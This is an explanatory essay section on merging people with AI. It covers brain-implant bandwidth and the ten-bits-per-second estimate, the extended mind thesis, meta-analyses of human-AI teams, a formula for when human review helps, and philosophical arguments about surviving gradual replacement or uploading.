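Vinge saw this difficulty in 1993. He thought a low-rate link might not need precisely chosen neurons, since people are good at learning, and that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes "with exquisite precision". The problem would be "vastly more intractable" if the link had to work alongside normal sight. He suggested putting the electrodes into animal embryos so that the brain would grow around them, which may make biological sense but would not help adults who want to merge with machines.

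The early history of retinal implants supports his caution. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) reported in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that after decades of work on electrodes that stimulate the eye's output neurons, every patient was still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business. However, those results come from an earlier generation of devices, and vision is unusually hard to restore.

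Stimulation has worked better with simpler messages. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), a review of what extra bandwidth can achieve, describes artificial touch sensations that helped a patient control a robotic arm, and implants that treat epilepsy or Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain in response to its activity. These devices create a sensation or calm an abnormal rhythm, but they don't deliver facts or thoughts.

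Jiang also argues that nobody will ever upload a physical skill in an instant. A pattern of brain activity from a skilled pianist would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscle control, hearing and habits of correcting errors. The skill is partly in the body, and stimulation might speed up practice but could not replace it. Jiang leaves open whether the same is true of abstract knowledge, which advocates of merging mostly care about.

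### Ultrasound and nanoparticles

Few healthy people will want their skull opened, so some companies are trying to build interfaces that don't require it. The best funded is Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded. In January 2026 it announced about $252 million in funding from OpenAI and other investors. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the aim as interfaces with "much higher bandwidth".

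The company's first approach combines ultrasound with engineered proteins. Sound waves can reach many centimetres into the brain, while current electrodes go in a few millimetres. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, co-founder Sumner Norman gives the resolution as about a hundred microns. A cube of cortex that size holds about a hundred neurons, so ultrasound gives a wide view but cannot distinguish individual cells. Used alone, it also detects brain activity mainly through changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons by a second or more. The proteins are meant to solve this by changing inside the neurons in ways that ultrasound can detect.

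Some of this already works in people. Forest Neurotech, where Norman and another Merge Labs co-founder previously worked, has used ultrasound chips to image patients' brains. The full combination does not exist. Getting the proteins into neurons would presumably require a gene therapy, and according to Core Memory, no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might also sit inside the skull, on the membrane around the brain, so even this less invasive approach may require surgery.

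Subsense is at an earlier stage. It plans to have people inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, then use magnetic coils in a cap to make the particles stimulate neurons or read their activity. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company has raised $27 million and has run some experiments on mice. The cap it showed in September 2026 was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil, now an adviser to the company, said in the article that the ultimate aim is to merge the smartphone with the brain. He has forecast microscopic machines inside the brain since 2005, but nobody has yet shown that Subsense's particles can stimulate neurons or read their activity in a person.

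Scanners outside the head can already be used to decode some language. Meta recorded nine volunteers for ten hours each with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and trained a model to decode the sentences they were typing. This might eventually help patients who cannot have surgery. But the volunteers were pressing real keys, so the computer could have got the same information more reliably from the keyboard.

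### The bandwidth argument and the ten-bit reply

Musk is building implants because, in his view, people think much faster than they can type. Zheng and Meister quote him as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem" because communicating through the fingers is "just too slow". If he is right, a wider channel would let a person and an AI exchange thoughts at a speed closer to the machine's.

In reply, Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits per second, whatever part of the body they use, so they argue that the fingers are not what limits the rate. A typical American home downloads about 262 million bits per second, according to Zimmer (2024) in The New York Times.

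Their derivation starts with an expert typist who copies a text at 120 words per minute. That is 2 words per second, or 10 characters per second at 5 characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information, as the founder of information theory, Claude Shannon, found in 1951 by measuring how well people guess the next letter. So the typist produces:

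2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Only choices that affect the task count as information. How hard a typist hits the keys does not count, because it does not change the text.

Finger speed might still limit typing, so Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, which separates taking information in from acting on it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a competitor who memorises one takes in about 65 bits. In a recent world record of 12.78 seconds, inspecting the cube took about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second with hardly any movement. Solving it took only slightly longer. If slow hands were the limit, inspection should have been far quicker than solving.

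The table compares some of their other figures with the results from implants. At 1 bit per character, Neuralink's 75 words per minute is about 6 bits per second.

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting through an implant (2021) | 1.5 |
| Memorising binary digits (world record) | 4.9 |
| Attempted speech through Neuralink's implant | about 6 |
| Tetris at a high rank | 7 |
| Expert typing | 10 |
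| StarCraft, professional player | 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.3 |
| Listening to spoken English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

"About 10 bits per second" loosely summarizes estimates that run as high as 50. The estimates differ partly because studies subtracted different amounts for the predictability of language, which is why speaking scores 39 and listening only 13, although a listener has to keep up with the speaker. The exact figure hardly matters to the argument about merging, though. If the true limit is 50, a perfect implant could let an expert typist communicate five times faster, which would be very useful but far less than the thousandfold gains that advocates talk about.

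The low rate is strange because the body takes in so much information. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones of one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister calculate that the brain discards all but about one part in a hundred million of the incoming information in producing behaviour. They admit that nobody knows why. Their best suggestion is that the brain evolved to steer an animal, which can go in only one direction at a time, and that thinking inherited this limit, so we can follow only one train of thought at a time.

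### Objections to the estimate

Zheng and Meister argue that photographic memory, a common objection to the figure, doesn't disprove it, because anyone who had it would win every memory contest, yet the champions stay close to 10 bits per second. They also discuss an artist who drew a whole city after a helicopter flight. If he correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he took in about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second.

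A better objection is that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei made this point, though he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information*, 2025). The implant maker Paradromics calculates that describing the position of 14 major joint groups, with 10 possible positions each, 10 times a second takes 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second.

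This figure is too high as a measure of information, because joints do not move independently and each step is mostly predictable from the one before. Still, moving a body well probably does take more than 10 bits per second, which matters for people who need an implant to control a robotic arm or an exoskeleton. It supports the case for merging much less, because Musk wants to speed up the exchange of ideas with an AI, and that exchange does not include the muscle adjustments that keep someone upright.

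Jiang raises the deeper problem that all these measurements end with something a person does, so they would miss a faster stream of thought that never led to an action. The cube inspection doesn't rely on the hands, but the competitor still has to remember the result and use it. How much thinking goes on behind the visible output remains an open question.

Neuralink's cursor provides a partial test of Zheng and Meister's view. It bypasses the hand, and its record falls within the 10 to 12 bits per second that they list for the best performance in laboratory movement tasks, as they would predict. A patient who reached 50 or 100 bits per second would be strong evidence against their view. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for the company's device on a benchmark the company created, but the benchmark measures how much information the hardware can carry, not how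 much a person can produce.

Jiang distinguishes between what a device can record, what a decoder can extract from the recording, and what the person means to express. The first two may grow enormously while the third hardly changes. An implant could detect that someone is tired, has noticed a mistake or is about to say a particular word, and an AI could use this to respond sooner. This is probably the best argument for high bandwidth, and it does not require people to think faster. But much of what the implant detected would be things the person had not chosen to say. Jiang points out that a word may be active in the brain as only one of several candidates, and that the user has to confirm it before it counts as their own. Each confirmation takes time, which brings back the limit the implant was supposed to remove.

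The low rate is also less limiting than it sounds, because a few words can call up a lot that the listener already knows. An AI that shares a person's background may therefore need very few bits to understand what the person wants. A slow link also does not rule out the chief-executive model of merging, in which the brain makes only the large decisions, since a yes-or-no answer takes one bit.

### A book in one second

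Suppose a book contains a million bits. At 1 bit per character, that is about 200,000 words, a long novel. The time needed to transfer it depends on the channel:

- At 10 bits per second it takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.
- At the 100 bits per second that Vinge wanted for stroke patients, it takes 10,000 seconds, or just under 3 hours.
- At the million bits per second that he thought possible through the optic nerve, it takes 1 second.

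The first figure is how long an expert typist would need to copy the book. Reading it would be quicker, taking about 6 to 10 hours at the listed 28 to 45 bits per second. The last figure is what makes implants exciting. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and Vinge's fast link could deliver that in under nine hours.

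But someone who received the book in one second would not yet know what was in it. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to 100 million bits per second, a hundred times Vinge's figure. A glance at a page sends an image of the whole page towards the brain in a fraction of a second, but the person still has to read it. Understanding a book means being able to answer questions about it, connect it with other things one knows and notice where it contradicts them. This work starts after the information arrives, so a faster channel into the same brain does not shorten it.

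An advocate could answer that a future implant would skip this work by changing the connections between neurons directly, so that the person woke up already knowing the book. No law of nature obviously forbids this, but it would be a different technology from a fast channel, and a high bit rate would be one of its smaller requirements. Engineers would have to work out what a particular brain would look like after reading the book, then alter an unknown but presumably huge number of connections without damaging anything else.

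The other possibility is to leave the book in the computer and let the person consult it at will, as people already do easily with a phone. An implant would make consulting it quicker and more private, but the person would still have to take in each answer at the usual speed.

### Bostrom's objections and the engineers' replies

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought implants an unpromising route to superintelligence. He started with the medical risks, such as infection, bleeding and electrodes that move. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person has far less to gain. Merge Labs accepts the point and has built its business on it. Mikhail Shapiro, another of its co-founders, says the company is designing "something that we ourselves would want to use". Methods that avoid electrodes still carry risks, though. A gene therapy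 that spreads through the whole brain or a dose of nanoparticles might be harder to reverse than a removable implant.

Bostrom also argued that existing senses already carry more than enough information. If the brain could learn to interpret data that an implant fed into the cortex, it could presumably learn to interpret the same data as a picture on a screen, without surgery. Zheng and Meister similarly recommend alternatives to implants for blind people, who could have software describe a scene aloud, and for the many paralysed people who can still speak. Norman replies that the brain is "the everything interface", so a device that reached all of it could affect experience in ways that no screen can. That may well be true of touch, mood or the feeling of controlling a limb, but it is a weak reply about knowledge, because text and pictures already deliver knowledge faster than anyone can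 absorb it.

His most fundamental objection is that brains share no common code. Computers can exchange files because they use standard formats, but each brain represents a concept in its own way, shaped by that person's history, so an implant has no standard file to send. Engineers answer that a decoder can learn each brain's code separately, as every working implant does. Brains may also have more in common than he suggests. Roth's speech decoder started from recordings of other people and even other species, which makes sense only if some patterns are shared across brains.

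These replies work for movement and speech because engineers training the decoder know where the target was or which sentence the patient was trying to say. Nobody has an independent record of what an abstract thought contained. The obvious way to label one is to ask the person to put it into words, but then the decoder learns to predict the words.

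## Joining people and AI without implants

A person who wants to merge with a machine could use their eyes and fingers instead of an implant. On one philosophical view, people who rely on a tool in the right way have already merged with it. That view is about where a mind ends. Whether the enlarged mind thinks any better than the machine would alone is a separate question that experiments can test.

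### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) start from Tetris, a video game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude it for being outside the skull.

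Under what philosophers call the parity principle, a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

The best-known example applies this to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes new information in it. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. A twin of Otto who had written down 51st Street by mistake would walk to 51st Street, even though nothing inside his head was different.

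On this view, the speed of the connection, Musk's main concern, hardly matters. Clark and Chalmers imagine another museum-goer, Lucy, whose memory has a slow link to the rest of her brain. She takes longer to recall the museum's address, but she still believes the museum is there.

Not every tool qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
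2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads in it.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

They are unsure about the last condition, because people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They also allow that another person could serve the same purpose as the notebook. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's memory might hold some of the other's beliefs.

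### Coupled to a mind or part of it

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of confusing being connected to a mind with being part of one. They joke that a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 "because it was coupled to the mathematician." The neurons that lead into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Similarly, Otto's notebook need not be part of his memory, even if he always carries it and trusts it completely.

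A defender can reply that Clark and Chalmers require more than a connection, because the information in the notebook must also guide what Otto does, as a belief would. A rock that he always carried and trusted would not meet this requirement, since it contains no information about where the museum is.

Adams and Aizawa think the nature of the process matters as well as its role. They propose that thinking must involve content that doesn't get its meaning from convention. A stop sign means "stop" only because people have agreed that it does, and the ink in Otto's notebook also gets its meaning by agreement. Nobody had to agree on what a pattern of brain activity would mean. They admit that their proposal isn't a settled test, because psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

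They also based their argument on evidence that brains process information differently from devices. Brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, they wrote, while phones and personal computers could not. Computers can now do all three, which removes part of the evidence but does not show that they do these things the way a brain does.

Progress in AI may strengthen the case that a person and an AI remain two separate minds. An AI that can hold a conversation and solve problems by itself seems less like a notebook and more like a second thinker. Two colleagues who talk all day still have two minds, and anyone who claims that a person and a chatbot share one would need to argue for it.

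### Does a chatbot qualify?

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of their conditions for most people. A chatbot on a phone comes closer to meeting them because it is nearly always within reach and answers plain questions, and some users rarely make a decision without it.

The difficulty is trust. Otto does not check his notebook against other sources, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should check the answers of a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), because its confidence does not reliably indicate whether it is right. Someone who uses the model well therefore fails the condition of automatic acceptance, and the model is "consulted, not extended". New answers also fail the condition that the user accepted the information in the past. A chatbot's stored record of what the user has told it is a better candidate, because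 it resembles Otto's notebook.

Other philosophers have proposed looser categories. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the term "AI extenders", which Hernández-Orallo and Vold introduced in 2019 and which does not require automatic acceptance. The risks listed for extenders are that people may lose their own skills, become dependent on the tool, or be manipulated through it. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) places some work with generative AI between creation that a person steers from within and thinking that extends into outside tools. This seems to describe a writer who accepts a suggested sentence they had not planned but recognise as what they wanted.

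In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model could itself have an extended mind. They built "Digital Andy", which combines an OpenAI model with a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user asks something, a separate app finds the relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the question. The store is rather like Otto's notebook, but Otto looks things up himself, whereas the app does this for Digital Andy. The paper therefore concludes that Digital Andy probably does not have an extended mind. A footnote attributes this view to the lead author and adds that the three disagree about how much the point matters.

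If it does matter who starts the exchange, a person who asks a chatbot a question passes the test. But when an AI agent works alone for hours and then requests a person's approval for one step, the AI starts the exchange, and by the same reasoning the person looks like a resource that the AI consults. Smart and colleagues note that newer models already decide when to search or call on outside services.

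The trust condition is also awkward for people who hope to merge with AI this way, because a chatbot becomes part of someone's mind only when they stop checking it. At that point the two are as closely joined as the thesis allows, but the brain adds nothing to the answers. Whether people should keep checking depends on whether their checks improve the answers.

### Teams at the chessboard

Chess was an early test of combining people and computers. Vinge suggested in 1993 that tournaments admit human-computer teams. *The Rise and Fall*, an online history of such teams, dates the first event to 1998, when Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, met Veselin Topalov and both used the same chess software. They drew 3–3, and Kasparov won the tiebreak. A month earlier, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The software apparently cancelled much of his advantage because both players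 could now calculate equally well.

From 2005, "freestyle" chess tournaments let people enter with any combination of humans and machines. Two American amateurs with ordinary computers won the first one, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They knew which program to trust in each kind of position and which moves to make it examine for longer. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse process. For a few years this was the standard example of how people and AI would work together.

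It depended on people being able to see the programs' weaknesses. Programs of that time misjudged some long-term plans and blocked positions, so an experienced player could tell when to overrule them. As the programs improved, such mistakes became rarer and harder to spot. The best programs now play far better than any human, and a player who overrules one during a game will usually choose a worse move.

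In correspondence chess, players may use programs and take days over each move, and nearly all top-level games end in draws. A person may still contribute something, such as by choosing an opening that leads to difficult positions, but this seldom changes the result. Chess is an unusually harsh test of what people can add, because perfect play probably leads to a draw, and once programs are nearly perfect there is almost nothing left to improve. Medicine and science have more room for improvement, and their goals are not always as clearly defined.

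### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), with a small correction for sample size. A g of 1 means that one group's average was one standard deviation higher than the other's.

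On average, combinations of people and AI performed better than people alone (by an effect size of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23).

When people were better than the AI, teams of the two did beat either one alone, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Teams showed a loss of 0.27 when choosing between fixed options and a gain of 0.19 when creating something such as a text or an image, but the gain rested on only 34 results and could have been chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

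Most of these systems predate the current kind of chatbot. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. As of October 2026, it covers 420 papers. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Still, the two analyses show the same pattern despite sharing almost no studies. Because peer review is slow, many of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026.

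Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole task. This is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, but it fits what the 2024 analysis suggested from only three experiments.

Medicine has some of the best individual trials. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after forming their own. Physicians scored 75 per cent on difficult cases with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 per cent when it went first. The AI alone scored 87 per cent according to the results section and 90 per cent according to the abstract. Although the interface was built for collaboration, the physicians who used it did not outperform the AI alone. The AI's lead over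 them was too small to be statistically significant.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared physicians and AI on five cases, and the joint answers scored almost exactly the same as the AI's alone.

In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, by contrast, 30 healthcare professionals assessed written explanations about end-of-life care. They rated AI drafts revised by a physician as more medically valid than texts by either a physician or AI alone. The result comes from a single hospital and a set of scenarios, but the difference was large.

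| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing difficult cases (score) | 75% | 87–90% | 82–85% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine cases (points) | 29.0 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| End-of-life explanations (share rated 4 or higher) | 65% | 53% | 85% |

According to the 2024 analysis, the same group of researchers ran the hotel and bird experiments, using the same design for both. In the table, the human-AI team outperforms both people alone and the AI alone only on the two tasks where people alone did better than the AI.

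*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies and reports that most found benefits for human-AI teams, usually on short-term measures rather than patient outcomes. A team can show such benefits without outperforming the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a separate meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, which found that teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

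### When a human reviewer helps

A little algebra explains much of this pattern. Suppose a machine gives the right answer with probability p, and a person then reviews every answer. The person fixes a fraction d of the machine's errors and spoils a fraction f of its right answers. The team's accuracy is:

A = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)d

The first term counts right answers that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts errors that the reviewer fixes. Review improves on the machine only if A is greater than p, which simplifies to:

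(1 − p)d > pf, or d/f > p/(1 − p)

As the machine improves, it makes fewer errors for the person to fix and gives more right answers for the person to spoil. The ratio d/f that the reviewer needs therefore rises steeply:

| Machine's accuracy | d/f must exceed | Most right answers a reviewer can spoil while fixing 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 | 22% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
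| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.06% |

A reviewer who fixes most of a machine's errors can still make the results less accurate. Suppose the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, and the reviewer fixes 60 per cent of its errors but makes 5 per cent of its right answers wrong. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 30 errors and introduces about 48, so accuracy falls from 95 to about 93 per cent.

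The formula also limits how many of the AI's errors people could have fixed, and how many of its right answers they could have spoiled, in the bird and hotel experiments. With birds, accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent, so people must have fixed at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors, even if they spoiled none of its right answers. With hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 73 to 69 per cent. If people fixed half of the AI's errors there, they must have spoiled about 24 per cent of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain the difference.

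If a person always replaced the machine's answer with their own, the team would be only as accurate as that person. Someone less accurate than the machine can therefore help only by overriding it selectively, which means knowing where it tends to fail.

The machine can help by flagging its low-confidence answers. Suppose the 95-per-cent machine flags 100 of its 1,000 answers, and these include 40 of its 50 errors. It is right on only 60 per cent of the flagged answers, so d/f only has to exceed 1.5. The same reviewer, checking only these, would fix 24 errors and spoil 3 right answers, raising overall accuracy to about 97 per cent. This may partly explain why dividing the work helps. It works only as long as the person can resolve cases that the machine cannot.

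Some errors also do more harm than others. If fixing an error prevents ten times as much harm as spoiling a right answer causes, the required ratio falls tenfold, from 99 to about 10 for a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time. So it can make sense for a person to check a very accurate machine before it does something irreversible, even if most of the person's corrections are wrong.

### The human bottleneck

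Reviewing also takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first spent an average of 631 seconds per case. At that rate, a physician working eight hours without a break would finish about 45 cases, however many the AI could prepare.

Computer engineers have a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If the person's part took up a fraction s of the original working time, and the machine speeds up everything else by a factor of k, the whole job speeds up by:

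1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Even with an infinitely fast machine, the speedup cannot exceed 1/s, where s is the share of the original working time that the machine cannot shorten. Licklider found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. If a computer had done all of that instantly, he would have worked about 6.7 times as fast. That is a large gain for a scientist, but far less than the thousandfold and millionfold extensions Kurzweil predicts. To do a 40-hour job a thousand times as fast, the person and machine together would have to finish in 144 seconds, including any time the person needed to understand what the machine had done.

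An implant might save some typing time, but the person would still have to judge the answer. The person could instead check a random sample of the machine's work, or only the final result. This removes most of the delay but lets more individual errors through. The person then manages the machine, which is a much looser relationship than the one between two parts of one mind.

All this weakens the claim that merging will keep people competitive. The incentive to combine people with AI is strong at first, but once the AI is good enough that human review makes it slower and less accurate, the incentive is to leave people out. People may remain useful for a long time in tasks where they notice things the AI misses, as the physicians who revised the end-of-life explanations seem to have done. But that depends on such tasks existing, and joining people closely to an AI doesn't create them.

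### Goals, values and responsibility

The reviewer formula assumes that someone has already decided which answers are right. This is reasonable for classifying birds, but less so for deciding how a dying patient should spend their last weeks, because the patient's own wishes help determine the right answer. An AI might learn to predict those wishes very well, but its prediction would be correct only because it matched what the patient wanted.

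People can therefore contribute goals and values even to a machine that is better than they are at every task with a checkable answer. This need not slow the machine much, since a person can choose a goal once and leave the machine to pursue it. But an AI that selects and describes the options can influence that choice. People's ability to contribute goals is also a weak argument for merging, because they can set goals for a separate machine, as employers do for employees.

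Responsibility is another reason to keep a person involved. Vaccaro and colleagues point out in the 2024 analysis that where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, it makes sense to compare the team with people working alone. The team then only has to do better than the unaided person, which it usually does.

The person in such a team may not have real control. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it. A physician might approve the answers of a system that is right 99 per cent of the time without being able to tell which answers are wrong. That physician can be blamed for a mistake but has little chance of preventing it.

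## Whether the person survives, and whether one can choose it in advance

Kurzweil expects machines to supply nearly all of a merged mind's capacity, but he does not think they will replace anyone. In a passage quoted in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), he writes that the AIs will become part of people, so "it is we who will be doing those things". If he is wrong, the merged mind will still work, but the person who agreed to merge may be dead. The danger is greatest with replacement and emulation, which may destroy the original brain.

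### One neuron at a time

The best argument for survival relies on gradual change. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, part of a longer essay from 2010, imagines tiny robots that enter the brain. Each attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes its place. The replacement responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. Suppose that a man called Dave swaps 1 per cent of his brain for such parts every month for 100 months, and call him Daveₙ after n months. The argument is then:

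1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If a is the same person as b, and b is the same person as c, then a is the same person as c.
3. So Dave₁₀₀, who has no neurons left, is Dave.

The second premise is part of what "same" means. Someone who denies the first has to say that one particular swap kills Dave. But the robots could replace one neuron at a time, and it is hard to believe that losing one neuron is fatal. A critic could instead hold that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies slowly. Chalmers replies that the everyday replacement of matter in the brain would then be slowly killing everyone. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the brain replaces the molecules inside its neurons but keeps most of the neurons for life.

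Dave also has to stay conscious, since a machine that acted like him but felt nothing would be no use to him. If his consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have to end it entirely. If it faded, he would at some stage see only black and white, say, but sincerely believe that he saw colours. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that Dave stays fully conscious. Some patients with brain damage are badly wrong about their own experience, insisting that they can see when they are blind. But they also bump into things and reason poorly about why, whereas Dave's behaviour and reasoning would be unimpaired.

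Chalmers also predicts that most people will accept gradual replacement once their friends have gone through it. He is probably right, but their acceptance would prove little about whether a person survives the process. The new parts reproduce everything Dave does, including what he says about himself, so he would tell his friends he was fine whether or not he was.

### The trouble with copies

Chalmers imagines a scanner that copies Dave's mind into a computer without harming him, which leaves BioDave, who has the old body, and DigiDave, the upload. They cannot both be Dave, because they would then be the same person, yet one may have a headache while the other does not. BioDave seems to have the better claim to be Dave. But if DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the original brain would make him Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading kills Dave and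 leaves a copy.

The objection applies to the view that a person is a pattern. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which lasts although the water keeps changing. This view explains how people survive changes in their matter, but two streams can have the same pattern. Kurzweil saw the problem, and expected to disagree if someone copied him in his sleep and told him the next morning that his old body was no longer needed.

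A defender of the pattern view can add that DigiDave is Dave as long as nobody else has a better claim. But then a technician could change who DigiDave was just by forgetting to destroy the old brain. The defender could also require the pattern to pass through an unbroken series of stages, as it does in gradual replacement. But gradual replacement can produce rival claimants too. Suppose the robots keep every neuron they remove and reassemble the brain in another room. (This is an old puzzle about a ship whose owner replaces every plank while someone else rebuilds the ship from the discarded ones.) After 100 months there is a machine that developed continuously from Dave and a living brain made of all his original neurons.

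Chalmers points out that it is hard to see why the speed of replacement should matter. If Dave survives replacement over 100 months, he should presumably survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds, and finally all at once. This seems to support the view that people survive destructive uploading, but someone who finds the copying objection convincing can follow the same steps backwards and conclude that gradual replacement kills Dave too. Chalmers leans towards survival in both cases, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading and calls gradual uploading the safest.

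Other philosophers are divided. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey about a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In that survey, 38 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent the view that the person dies. The 2020 edition included a question about uploading itself, and about 54 per cent answered that the person dies and 27 per cent that the person survives.

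### Whether identity is what matters

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people should care whether later mental states grow out of their present ones in the right way, through memory, intention and character, rather than whether they remain the same person. Suppose surgeons put each half of someone's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with the original person's memories and character. If only one transplant had worked, most people would say the person had survived, and it would be strange if the success of the second turned this into a death. Parfit concluded that the person is not identical to either patient but has lost nothing important, because both patients' mental states grow out of the original person's in the right way.

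If Parfit is right, DigiDave does not have to be Dave for the upload to be worth having. This view is hard to accept about oneself, though. Parfit imagined a traveller whose replica is safely on Mars, but the scanner has damaged the traveller's own heart and he will die within days. Parfit thought having the replica live on was about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in the traveller's position would surely feel that they were about to die. They disagree with Parfit about whether who a person is depends on some further fact beyond physical and mental connections. Parfit thought there was no such fact, and that the traveller's fear rests on a mistake.

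The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that a full merger with AI may amount to death. She points out that a program is abstract, like an equation, and an equation does not think or do anything. If a mind is instead a program running on a particular machine, then the particular run seems to matter, and starting the program on a second machine starts a second mind.

She also uses enhancement to challenge the pattern view. An enhanced mind has a different pattern, so anyone who says that the person is the pattern needs a rule for which changes a person can survive. Nobody has a convincing one, so someone who keeps adding artificial parts cannot tell whether they are improving themselves or building a successor. This is an argument from ignorance, and it does not show that merging kills anyone, but ignorance is a good reason for caution when the person might die.

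### What whole brain emulation would require

The thought experiments so far have assumed perfect substitutes for neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

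To emulate a brain, researchers need to record its neurons in action, map the connections between them, and build a model that fits both sets of data and can control a body. Mapping destroys the brain, because technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice. The only kind of uploading anyone is working towards is therefore destructive. No one has built anything like the robots that gradual replacement would need.

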